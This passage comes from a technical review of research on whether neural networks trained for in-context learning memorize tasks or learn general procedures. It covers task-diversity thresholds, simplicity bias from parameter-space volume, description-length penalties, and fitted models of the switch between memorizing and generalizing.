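Above this threshold, the network moves away from the solution with the lowest training penalty. The theorem that the Bayesian predictor minimizes the penalty still holds, but here that predictor is the memorizing one, and training doesn't reach it. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the result "non-Bayesian", although the network behaves like a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers slopes that never occurred in training.

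They also checked whether the networks were simply undertrained. The threshold for a smaller, four-layer transformer lay between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and training it for two million steps did not move it. Below the threshold, these networks approached ridge regression early in training and then turned back toward the memorizing predictor. The step at which they turned back grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so it about doubled when the number of tasks quadrupled. Above 2^10 tasks, the networks had not turned back after two million steps, although the power law predicts that they would have. The evidence isn't conclusive, since training was finite and the weight updates shrank to zero by the end of each run.

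Another possible explanation is that the network memorizes the tasks imprecisely, so its stored slopes blur into a prior that also covers new tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored task in the memorizing predictor with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this predictor, so blurred memory of this kind does not explain the transformer's accuracy.

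### Dimension, network size and weight decay

Raventós and colleagues measured the approximate thresholds in the table below with a larger, 12-layer transformer. The other columns show how thinly the training tasks cover the space of slopes. A regular grid of 16,384 tasks would have 3.4 values for each of eight slopes.

| Features | Threshold | Grid values per slope at the threshold | Tasks needed for 3.4 values per slope |
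|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2^14 = 16,384 | 3.4 | 16,384 |
| 16 | 2^15 = 32,768 | 1.9 | 268 million |
| 32 | 2^16 = 65,536 | 1.4 | 7.2 × 10^16 |

Doubling the number of features only doubled the threshold, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grew exponentially. With 2^20 tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension, but the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge regression as features were added. The transformer's success on new tasks therefore doesn't come from having stored a task near every possible one.

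Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, over three orders of magnitude. This consistently lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate. In the small transformer, adding layers or widening them raised the threshold, so larger networks kept memorizing up to a larger number of tasks. Widening the standard eight-layer transformer did not change the threshold.

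### Away from enumeration

Hubinger and colleagues argue that more varied tasks favor networks that optimize as they run. In the regression experiment, though, the memorizing predictor searches over hypotheses. Just below the threshold, it scores more than 16,000 candidates against each new dataset and weights them by fit, whereas ridge regression solves one small system of equations without comparing candidates. Adding tasks thus moved the network's behavior away from a predictor defined by enumeration and toward one with a closed formula.

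However, the outputs do not show how the network computes them. For the earlier dataset, with y = 2 at x = 1, y = 4 at x = 2 and a noise variance of 1, ridge regression gives a slope of 10/6, or about 1.667. A program could compute this by division. It could also start with a guess of w = 0 and repeatedly add a tenth of 10 − 6w, which gives 1, 1.4, 1.56, 1.624 and so on. This procedure, gradient descent on a criterion, is closer to a search. Several researchers have shown how to set a transformer's weights so that its layers carry out such steps, but Raventós and colleagues point out that this does not establish that trained transformers work this way.

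The memorizing predictor's outputs are just as ambiguous, because a network with 32 stored tasks might recognize the right one from a few distinctive features of the data without scoring all 32.

Raventós and colleagues also repeated the experiment with slopes drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. Above the threshold, the networks again behaved like the best predictor for the full distribution. That predictor has no formula as simple as ridge regression's, so the switch doesn't seem to require a simple formula.

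### Learning to classify from examples

The same kind of transition appears with images. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) created thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels with its own random matrix and shuffled the labels, so that "3" might stand for pictures of sevens. A transformer read a sequence of labelled images and predicted the label of each new image from the earlier images and their labels.

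The networks behaved in three ways, depending on the number of tasks. With few tasks, accuracy didn't improve with more examples, because the network had already learned every task. With more tasks, accuracy rose with more examples, but only on training tasks, which is how the memorizing predictor behaves. With at least 8,192 (2^13) tasks and a large enough network, accuracy also rose on new tasks.

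The ability carried over to other image collections. After 99 examples, a network trained only on scrambled digits classified 74 percent of digits, 62 percent of clothing pictures and 53 percent of Japanese characters correctly. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples reached 70, 51 and 38 percent. The network's accuracy on color photographs was much lower, at 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

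Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm as any function from a dataset and a query to a prediction that gets better as the dataset grows. Copying the label of the most similar earlier image would meet this definition, so "general-purpose" refers to how widely the procedure works and doesn't imply search. Across the types of network they compared, the amount of memory available while reading a sequence predicted performance better than the number of weights did. One would expect this if the networks compute answers from the input instead of looking them up.

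More tasks also made training harder. The loss often stayed nearly flat for tens of thousands of steps before it fell, and this plateau grew longer as Kirsch and colleagues added tasks. With too many tasks and too few sequences per step, networks were still on the plateau when training ended after 50,000 steps. Using one fixed labeling in part of every batch removed the plateau, although it made the data less varied. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that memorizing a little at first helps the network learn the general method later. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on several kinds of function shortened the plateau, but Kirsch and colleagues had used only variations on one problem.

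### A solvable model

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated where the transition falls in a simplified transformer. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps. For d features and ℓ examples, its prediction for a query x is essentially

ŷ = xᵀΓ · (d/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The sum is a rough estimate of the slopes, and training adjusts the d² entries of the matrix Γ to correct it. The model applies the same matrix to every dataset, so it cannot store a list of tasks and score each one.

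Lu and colleagues measured how much larger the model's error was on new tasks than on training tasks. In the limit of long inputs and plentiful data, with little noise, this gap is about 1 − k/d when the number of tasks k is below the number of features d, and zero when it is above. With 60 tasks and 100 features, the gap is about 0.4, while always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. The gap arises because 60 sets of slopes span only 60 of the 100 dimensions. Training gives the model no information about the other 40, so it misses on average 40 percent of the variation in a new set of slopes. The memorizing predictor, which interpolates between stored tasks, would need a number of tasks exponential in d to do well on new ones.

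Some steps in the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree with the results. Small nonlinear transformers with 20, 40 and 80 features also followed the predicted pattern, and their gap closed at somewhat fewer than d tasks.

For eight features, this theory puts the transition at about eight tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found it above 16,000. The two studies measured different things, since a network can do equally well on old and new tasks even when more training would move it toward memorizing. The networks also differed in how much they could memorize. The linear model cannot imitate the memorizing predictor once the tasks span the whole space. The nonlinear transformers of Lu and colleagues were shallow and trained on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of sequences, compared with 128 million for the eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues.

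### A race between memorizing and copying

None of these results explains why a network that could memorize its tasks stops doing so. One natural explanation is that it runs out of capacity to memorize them. Nguyen and Reddy tested this with their copying task, using lists of 100 items and two possible labels. The network memorized the labels when the training set had fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy them from the list when it had more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. In about 250 runs with close to 10,000 items, networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

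Their theory treats the network as two parts whose outputs add up. An attention layer copies, and a feed-forward network memorizes. Two numbers describe the copying part: β, how sharply it attends to the matching item, and w, how strongly the copied label affects the output. During the early part of training, they change at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w), dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β.

N is the length of the list, c₁ is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the memorizing part. Each rate depends on the other part's progress, so growth is very slow at first and then sudden. At the start, c₁ is one half. As the memorizing part learns the labels, c₁ falls toward zero and the copying part stops learning because there is no error left to learn from. The copying part barely affects memorizing until copying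 suddenly appears.

The copying part needs a time proportional to N × e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. The time needed for memorizing grows as the number of items to the power 0.7, and the threshold is the number of items at which the two times are equal. Nguyen and Reddy also worked out that if the memorizing part ran out of room, copying would always appear eventually, because some error would always remain. Their network never ran out of room, even with 50,000 items.

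The theory predicts that the threshold grows as the length of the list to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. It also makes a prediction about lists with exactly 50 items of each label. In an ordinary list, one label is usually slightly more common, and the repeated item is slightly more likely to have that label. This slight correlation pushes w in the right direction at the start. With the balanced lists, which lack it, the threshold rose sharply, and many networks never learned to copy.

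Nguyen and Reddy say that their theory does not rule out a role for capacity elsewhere, and later experiments with random processes found such a role. Gibson and colleagues, who traced separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing in their networks, found that a general solution first appeared at about 94 processes. Slowing only the general circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which process it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The speed of learning therefore decided which solution came first. But below about 7,000 processes, the general solution eventually gave way to memorizing if training continued. Gibson and colleagues estimated this second threshold by extrapolating how long the changeover took, and they attribute it to the networks' limited room for storing processes.

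### Why program length is a poor guide

If training selected the shortest program, these thresholds would be different. Copying a label from a list takes perhaps 300 bits of code, and memorizing takes at least one bit per item, so copying is shorter once there are more than about 300 items. The networks of Nguyen and Reddy kept memorizing until there were about 10,000. Doubling the length of the list also raises the threshold about 2.7 times, even though it changes the length of neither program. By the same theory, lowering the starting value of β by one raises the threshold about fourfold, and the starting value has nothing to do with the length of the program that training ends with.

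The regression results do not fit either. Ridge regression takes a few hundred bytes of code, while each stored task takes eight numbers, or 128 bits at 16 bits per number. Memorizing therefore becomes the longer program at a few dozen tasks or fewer, but the transformers switched to ridge regression only when trained on more than 16,000.

A two-part code, which also counts errors, gives a threshold that is too high. Someone who knows the 32,768 tasks can encode the 16 outcomes of a sequence with at most 15 bits beyond those needed for the noise, because 15 bits are enough to identify the task. Ridge regression's Gaussian prior requires about 22 extra bits. Over 128 million sequences, the difference of at least 7 bits adds up to about 900 million bits, compared with 4 million for storing the tasks. The shortest total code would therefore memorize all 32,768 tasks, and its advantage would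 grow with more training data. The transformers, however, moved away from memorizing when they received more data. The calculation is only a guide, since the networks were trained on the squared error of single predictions.

A defender of the compression argument could reply that bits of code are the wrong measure for a network. A loop over 16,384 tasks takes a few lines of code. But with the usual proportions for its type, the eight-layer transformer has about 4,000 hidden units at each position in the sequence, too few to give every task a unit for its score. Memorizing may therefore be much more complex for a network than it looks in code. Weight decay made the networks switch earlier, which fits this view. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. But if complexity is defined by what a network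 can easily build and learn, it is no longer the length of the shortest program, and the proof that a general procedure is shorter than a table doesn't automatically apply.

### Other tasks and wider gaps

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also reports this switch from memorizing to generalizing under a range of conditions, in linear regression and in a task with balls and urns, where the network predicts the next draw from the draws so far. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on test tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Higher-dimensional problems need more training tasks to reach a similar accuracy.

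*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies a harder family of tasks, in which the outcome is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the features. It compares a kernel learner, which works with fixed features, with a learner that adapts its features to the data. The number of tasks ranged from 24 to 192 while the total stayed at 1.2 million training sequences, so more tasks meant fewer sequences for each. For both learners, training on more tasks narrowed the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new ones. The kernel learner's gap narrowed partly because it became less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner's narrowed mainly because it improved on new ones. The shift from memorizing to generalizing therefore doesn't depend on feature learning.

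Most of these experiments draw the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the new tasks fall between ones the network has seen. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) instead tests tasks from a region left out of training. Each regression task has a vector of slopes, and the training tasks are those whose vectors point within a certain angle of a fixed direction. The test tasks' vectors point almost the opposite way. Networks did well on the test tasks only when the training angle reached about 120 degrees, and this threshold was nearly the same for every number of dimensions tested. An angle of 120 degrees covers three quarters of all directions in three dimensions and more than 90 percent in eight.

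Ridge regression works equally well for slopes in any direction. A network that had learned it from a narrow cap would have passed the test, so the networks below the threshold must have learned something more specialized. That is reasonable for a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap, but it means that training on many tasks from one region doesn't produce a general procedure, however thoroughly the tasks cover it. Similar transitions appeared with noisy data and in nonlinear regression.

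### From thousands of tasks to 10^18 hypotheses

A large hypothesis space can still have a simple solution. Linear regression has infinitely many possible slopes, and ridge regression handles all of them with one formula. No comparably simple formula is known for the 4.2 × 10^18 causal graphs on ten variables. The general solutions in the regression, copying and random-process experiments take a few matrix operations or a search for matching items in the input. These experiments show that a network can find a general procedure when an easy one exists, but they provide much less evidence about problems where the only known general procedures compare many candidates.

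The alternatives are also different for a network that infers causal graphs. Its training usually draws a fresh graph for each sequence, so if it trained on 128 million sequences, as the regression network did, it would see at most one in 33 billion of the ten-variable graphs and hardly ever see the same one twice. Storing the graphs would not help, so the alternative to a general procedure is a collection of heuristics that work well on typical graphs. The regression experiments compare networks with a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, but not with a collection of heuristics. The same comparison would show that a network using heuristics matched neither predictor, but would reveal little about how it worked.

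The comparison also requires predictors that researchers can compute. Exact posteriors over causal graphs are infeasible beyond about twenty variables, so for larger graphs nobody can measure how far a network's answers are from the generalizing predictor's. For language models, Raventós and colleagues note that it is hard to divide a large collection of text into tasks or to measure how diverse those tasks are, so researchers cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on.

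## Whether networks with spare parameters still prefer short solutions

A network that is too small to store its answers has to find a more compact way to produce them. Most modern networks are *overparameterized*, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly, so lack of room can't be what makes them compress. Earlier researchers demonstrated this spare capacity by training image networks on a large collection of photographs with random labels. The networks memorized the random labels in not much more time than they needed to learn the real ones (recounted in Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*). If a network can store a table of everything it has seen, the claim that training favors short solutions needs support other than limited capacity.

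### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that networks with spare parameters favor simple functions because far more settings of the weights compute simple functions than complicated ones. Training starts from random weights and stops when it finds weights that fit the data, so it would tend to end at a simple function even though no part of the procedure measures simplicity.

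A network with one unit and two binary inputs shows the effect. The unit adds a weight for each input that equals 1, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. It can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. If the two weights and the constant come from a standard normal distribution, the functions appear with these frequencies:

| Function | Share of random draws, each |
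|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 27.7% |
| Copy one input; reverse one input (4 functions) | 4.8% |
| First or second; neither | 4.2% |
| One input but not the other; the opposite (4 functions) | 3.5% |
| First and second; not both | 1.5% |

If every function were equally common, each would take 7.1 percent of the draws, but the two constant functions together take more than half. Now suppose that the training data show an output of 1 whenever the first input is 1. Four functions fit: always 1, copy the first input, "first or second", and "first or not second". Among the random draws that fit the data, 69 percent always output 1. Volume matches description length only roughly, since "first or second" is almost three times as common as "first and second" even though each uses one operation.

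Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this experiment on a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. A function of those inputs is a list of 128 binary outputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a law that gives the function of rank r a probability of 1/(88.7 × r). The most common function therefore appears in about one draw in 89, while an even split would give each function a probability of 3 × 10^−39. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can directly measure only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolated from the fitted law.

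The common functions were all simple. As a computable substitute for description length, they used a measure that counts the new patterns in the list of outputs. The size of the smallest Boolean formula gave similar results. The pattern agrees with a bound from the theory of description length,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is its approximate description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound does not prove that a network favors simple functions. It says that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple.

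Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to compute nearly every function, adding parameters should hardly change the probability of each function. If so, a network with a thousand times more weights than it needs would prefer simple functions about as strongly as one with just enough.

### Whether training follows the volume

The argument assumes that, among weight settings that fit the data, gradient descent reaches each region with probability roughly proportional to its volume. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that this holds for idealized training that samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The chance of ending in a particular minimum is then proportional to the total posterior probability of the basin around it, so training can be more likely to end in a wide basin than in a deeper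 but narrower one. Ordinary gradient descent isn't designed to sample in this way.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on standard networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights and stopped each copy as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They recorded each copy's yes-or-no answers on a set of test examples and treated each distinct string of answers as a function. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each string, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

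The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for several datasets including digits and film reviews, and for plain stochastic gradient descent and four variants. Among the functions that fit the training data, the estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's structure, not the training method, is the main reason for the preference. Batch size, optimizer and details of the architecture still made small, measurable differences.

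In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the preference for simple functions, which gives stronger evidence than only observing it. They used networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, and drew the starting weights from a wider distribution, which makes simple functions less dominant. They trained the networks on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other half. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing. The networks with the weaker preference made significantly more errors than the others when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

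Their explanation depends on the number of functions with description length K, which grows like 2^K. If the probability of each one falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. This is roughly what happened with the narrow starting distribution. With the widest distribution, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But 10^25 is only about 2^83, too small to offset the total of 2^128 functions, so the network mostly produced complex ones.

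### Vendrov's matrix

Vendrov also doubted that volume could save the compression argument. A commenter on his post made the volume argument in general terms. Gradient descent does not evaluate descriptions, the commenter wrote, but it starts at a random point and selects models by their behavior, so it tends to find behaviors that occupy large regions of parameter space. A network can still memorize everything, but each additional detail it memorizes shrinks the region.

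Vendrov's counterexample is a model that multiplies its input by a single N × N matrix of parameters. Each matrix computes a different function, so no function has more parameter settings than another. A typical matrix also has no description shorter than the list of its entries. With N = 1,000 and 16 bits per entry, the list takes 16 million bits, and fewer than one matrix in 10^30 can be shortened by more than 100 bits. Vendrov granted that some simpler behaviors, those of matrices that can't be inverted, take up more volume than the behavior of any particular invertible matrix. But a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so the pressure toward short descriptions is infinitesimal.

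The matrix violates an assumption the commenter had already identified, that behaviors are coarser than models. The single unit with two inputs satisfies this assumption because rounding the total to 0 or 1 makes infinitely many weight settings compute the same function. Without the rounding, each setting would compute a different function, as in Vendrov's example. Mingard and his co-authors also used yes-or-no outputs in their experiments. An inference network outputs probabilities, so applying the volume argument to it requires deciding how similar two posteriors must be to count as the same behavior.

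Vendrov suggested that large networks generalize because gradient descent finds functions with a small norm (roughly, small weights) rather than functions with a short description. He pointed to a proof for logistic regression. Mingard and colleagues cite a result of this kind, that gradient descent without any penalty settles on the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin.

Small weights can have a long description, even in a very simple model. Suppose a linear model has n features and one training example with the answer 1, and each feature is randomly +1 or −1 on that example. Gradient descent from zero gives every feature a weight of 1/n with the sign of the feature. The sum of the squared weights is 1/n, so it shrinks as the model grows. But a description of the weights has to include the n random signs, so it gets one bit longer with every added feature.

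### Double descent

The best-known evidence that extra parameters help is *double descent*. While a model has fewer parameters than training examples, its error on new cases follows the textbook pattern, falling and then rising as the model grows. When the model grows well past the size at which it can fit the training data exactly, the error drops markedly again.

Double descent shows that large models can avoid overfitting, but it is weak evidence that they find short programs. One possible explanation is that a larger network has more functions to choose from and picks a simpler one, in which case spare parameters would strengthen the preference for simplicity. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that kernel methods and Gaussian processes also show double descent. A kernel method with a fixed kernel only reweights features that existed before training, so it can't replace a stored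 table with an algorithm. An explanation of double descent therefore has to cover these models too, and the shrinking weights in the linear example are one candidate.

### Functions and algorithms

Even where the volume argument works, it applies to the function a network computes, not the algorithm it uses. In the Boolean inference example, the table of full posteriors and the enumerating program compute the same function, so counting weight settings by function would group them together. Deciding between them would require counting the weight settings for each algorithm separately, which none of these experiments did.

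The bound is also one-sided. It limits the probability of a complex function but doesn't guarantee that a simple function is probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that functions that turn up in random sampling usually lie close to the bound, but that observation doesn't cover functions that almost never turn up. The exact posterior over causal graphs on ten variables may be one of these. Its description is short, but a network with a few dozen layers can't score all 4.2 × 10^18 graphs, so perhaps very few or no settings of its weights compute the exact posterior.

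### A price for complexity that training pays off

The networks trained on fixed sets of tasks make it possible to measure the preference for simplicity in inference networks themselves. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, treats training as a choice between the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. Each starts with a prior probability that depends on its complexity, and the training data then count for or against it. The balance between them is

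ln(P_M / P_G) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

P_M and P_G are the probabilities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and N is the amount of training. ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's, and K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the two predictors. The network's predicted output is the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by P_M and P_G.

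When there are many tasks to store, the complexity term favors generalizing, and it dominates early in training, so the network generalizes. The loss term favors memorizing and grows with training, so the network shifts toward memorizing if training continues. When α is 0.5, doubling the complexity gap quadruples the training needed to reach the switch. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap, so the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

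The equation has three free parameters:

- α describes how inefficiently training uses its data. A perfect Bayesian learner would have α = 0, so that every example counted in full.
- β describes how strongly the network penalizes long descriptions. At β = 1, each extra bit halves the prior probability.
- γ sets the overall weight of the loss.

To estimate K_M and K_G, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any stored tasks, and compressed the result with four standard tools. They took the smallest file as the description length. They trained small transformers on linear regression, the balls-and-urns task, and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's copying task. Each combination of settings had 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted the three parameters to 80 percent of the combinations of training time and task number and kept the rest for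 testing.

The equation fit the transformers' predictions very closely. In regression, it explained on average 97 percent of their variation (R² = 0.97). In classification, its average agreement with the networks was 0.92, and in the urn task the average rank correlation was 0.97. The equation has little room to overfit because it uses only three parameters for all 11 runs and their checkpoints. But the analysis assumes that the network is some mixture of the two predictors, and it excludes early training, when this isn't yet true.

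The exponent β shows how far real training is from a preference for the shortest program. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed it, which amounts to setting it to 1, the equation penalized complexity much more than the transformers did. For example, storing 4,096 regression tasks takes about 524,000 bits at 16 bits per number. That would be the generalizing predictor's initial advantage at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 the advantage would be about 720 bits, which far less training could overcome.

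As Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks' feed-forward layers, where much of their storage lies, the best-fitting β decayed exponentially and the networks memorized more. The researchers suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less. If so, the worry about spare parameters is at least partly correct, because extra parameters weaken the pressure to compress without removing it.

In one group of experiments, program length was a poor measure of complexity for a transformer. With 16-dimensional items in the classification task, the Python programs for memorizing a few items and for copying from the input were about equally long, but the transformers strongly preferred to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues fit those cases well only after multiplying the length of the copying program by five. They call their simple relation between program length and complexity for a transformer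 a crucial limitation of their analysis.

### The drift toward memorizing

Raventós and colleagues had reported that above a threshold number of tasks, further training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers moved closer to ridge regression throughout training, but they moved closer to the memorizing predictor faster. Their relative position between the two therefore shifted toward memorizing throughout training.

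Both findings could be true for their own runs. Raventós and colleagues' thresholds were well above 512 tasks, and their networks trained on far more sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues think that a network would probably switch to memorizing at any number of tasks in their experiments if it trained long enough, but they have not run most of those experiments that long. Their equation also allows the waiting time to become infinite when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

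At a constant learning rate, the drift often leveled off before the network reached the memorizing predictor. Gradually lowering the learning rate removed the plateau in some runs. In regression, this worked when training began with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000. In the urn task, it let networks with 256 and 512 tasks switch to the memorizing predictor, but only with budgets of two million and ten million steps, and later than the equation predicted. A network that would memorize only after a billion steps can, for practical purposes, be treated as one that generalizes.

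### Compressing the data without compressing the network

Another argument is that the training objective itself favors simplicity. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) starts from *prequential coding*, which compresses a dataset one item at a time. A learner predicts each item from the items before it, and the more probability it gives to the item that occurs, the fewer bits that item takes to encode. Suppose a coin lands heads four times, and the learner starts with no information about the coin's bias. It gives heads a probability of 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Encoding the tosses takes 1 + 0.58 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 2.32 bits, compared with 4 bits for a learner that always gives heads a probability of 1/2.

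The sum of these code lengths is exactly the loss that a network minimizes when it learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Training a network for in-context learning therefore trains it to compress datasets. The learner that compresses best finds a simple explanation after a few items, because an overcomplicated explanation predicts the next item badly.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by changing only which item the network had to predict. One transformer predicted new items, as usual, and another predicted items it had already seen, which rewards fitting the data but not generalizing. To keep the second network from looking up the answer in its input, they made both networks first compress the input into a short summary. Given 15 points from a noisy polynomial, the network trained on old items fitted wiggly curves with high powers of x, while the network trained on new items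 found simpler curves, closer to the true one. With long inputs the two generalized equally well, because plentiful data rule out complicated curves that are wrong.

So the network learns to prefer simple hypotheses about each dataset, which is what a Bayesian posterior with a sensible prior does anyway. That is a different matter from the network being simple. A full account of the compression has to include the learner:

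K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T),

up to a small constant. K(D) is the description length of the dataset D, L(D; T) is the cost of encoding it with the learner T, and K(T) is the description length of the learner. The training loss contains only L. Elmoznino and colleagues expect K(T) to stay low if training covers many datasets, because the learner can't overfit to one of them.

Variety stops a learner from memorizing one dataset, but it also makes the learner's own length matter less, as in any two-part code. A network of a million 16-bit weights adds an eighth of a bit per sequence when its length is spread over 128 million sequences, so a network twice as long would shorten the total code if it saved more than another eighth of a bit on each one. With unlimited simulated data, even a perfect compressor of the whole training set would use a very long program for a tiny gain in accuracy.

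In one test problem, a version of the game Mastermind, the hypotheses were the 1,679,616 possible codes of eight digits, each from 1 to 6. A program could score them all against the evidence. The transformer receives random guesses at a hidden code, along with how many digits in each guess are correct in value and position and how many are correct in value. It predicted well after few guesses, but with many guesses, a separate network trained from scratch on the same guesses did better. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute this partly to the transformer's single pass through its layers, while the other network could train for as long as it needed. A transformer that scored all the codes would not have fallen behind, so this one was evidently using an approximation that needed less computation.

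GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was also tested on Mastermind, with a description of the rules and worked examples. It did much worse than the small transformer trained on the game, and worse than a baseline that predicts scores only from how common each has been. Training on a vast range of text did not give GPT-4 an inference procedure that worked on this problem.

### Penalties that do not keep the shortest solution

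Developers usually add a penalty on the weights, which might supply the missing pressure toward a short network description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), by Abudy and colleagues, tests this on tasks that include recognizing formal languages, such as strings of brackets in which every opened bracket closes. For each task, they started with a "golden" recurrent network that solves it exactly and continued training it. If the training objective favored the exact solution, further training would leave the network unchanged or move it to an equally good solution.

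Gradient descent moved the networks away from the exact solution, with or without a penalty on the weights. Every model that Abudy and colleagues trained with the two standard penalties, on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2), had a higher test loss after training than before. When they replaced the penalty with the network's description length, the networks usually kept the exact solution or found a shorter version of it. This objective can't be optimized by gradient descent in the usual way, so they used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks at random and keeps those with the best scores. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found that the correct solution for one formal language was not an optimum of the common objectives, even with dropout or early stopping, but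 was an optimum under description length.

An exact solution is unstable without a penalty on description length. Suppose that a string continues with probability 0.5 at some point, and that 520 of 1,000 training strings happen to continue. Predicting 0.52 lowers the network's training loss by only 1.15 bits over the whole training set, while writing 0.52 in place of 0.5 takes several more bits. An objective based on description length therefore keeps the correct value, but ordinary training moves to 0.52 because it doesn't count the bits needed to write the parameters.

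L2 does not fix the problem because it penalizes the size of the weights rather than their description length. A weight of 8 incurs 64 times the penalty of a weight of 1, although it takes only three more binary digits to write. A weight of 0.52 incurs only about 8% more penalty than a weight of 0.5, although it takes many more binary digits to write. The penalty also pulls every weight toward zero, including weights that must be large for an exact solution.

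However many spare parameters a network has, a penalty on weights can favor general solutions over memorized ones. If memorizing takes one weight of size 1 per item, and copying takes a fixed set of weights whose squares add up to 1,000, an L2 penalty favors copying once there are more than 1,000 items. This fits the finding that weight decay lets regression networks generalize with fewer training tasks. But the penalty favors the solution with the smallest weights, which need not have the shortest program.

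Abudy and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may work as well as it does because it optimizes imperfectly. A network that fully minimized its training loss would overfit completely.

### What changes as networks grow

Valle Pérez and colleagues expect, from their volume argument, that the preference for simple functions stays about the same as parameters are added. This seems to conflict with the measurements of Wurgaft and colleagues, whose fitted penalty on complexity fell as feed-forward layers grew wider. One possible reason is that the volume argument applies only once a network can compute nearly every function. The transformers of Wurgaft and colleagues had feed-forward layers of 32 to 512 units and up to 4,096 tasks to store, so widening them may have been what made memorizing possible. If so, the penalty should stop falling once networks have ample room. Consistent with this,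 widening the larger transformer of Raventós and colleagues didn't move its threshold, but nobody has measured the penalty over a wide enough range of sizes to settle the question.

Learning speed can favor a general solution even when a network has spare parameters, as in Nguyen and Reddy's copying networks, but if training continues long enough, a slower solution with a lower loss can replace it. The volume argument predicts a lasting preference, but only for simple functions on yes-or-no problems, and it doesn't distinguish between algorithms. Pressure to shorten the program has the weakest support, since the usual training objectives don't include program length, and its share of the total description length shrinks as the data grow.

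When an inference network sees a newly simulated hypothesis at every step, rough heuristics compete with more exact procedures, and the weaker penalty has a different effect. In the Boolean example, the enumerating program is 2,800 bits longer than the rule that predicts the more common label, and it might save 0.8 bits on each dataset. If the equation of Wurgaft and colleagues applied to this pair, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the enumerating program would overtake the rule after about 12 million datasets at β = 1, but after only about 2,100 at β = 0.5.

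These parameter values are guesses, and a network of fixed depth can't run the enumerating program anyway, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the values. In this setting a larger network can use a longer procedure for a small improvement in accuracy, so its solution need not be close to the shortest one. Even if the shortest program is a search, we could then infer little from that about what a large network does.

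## What has been found inside trained networks

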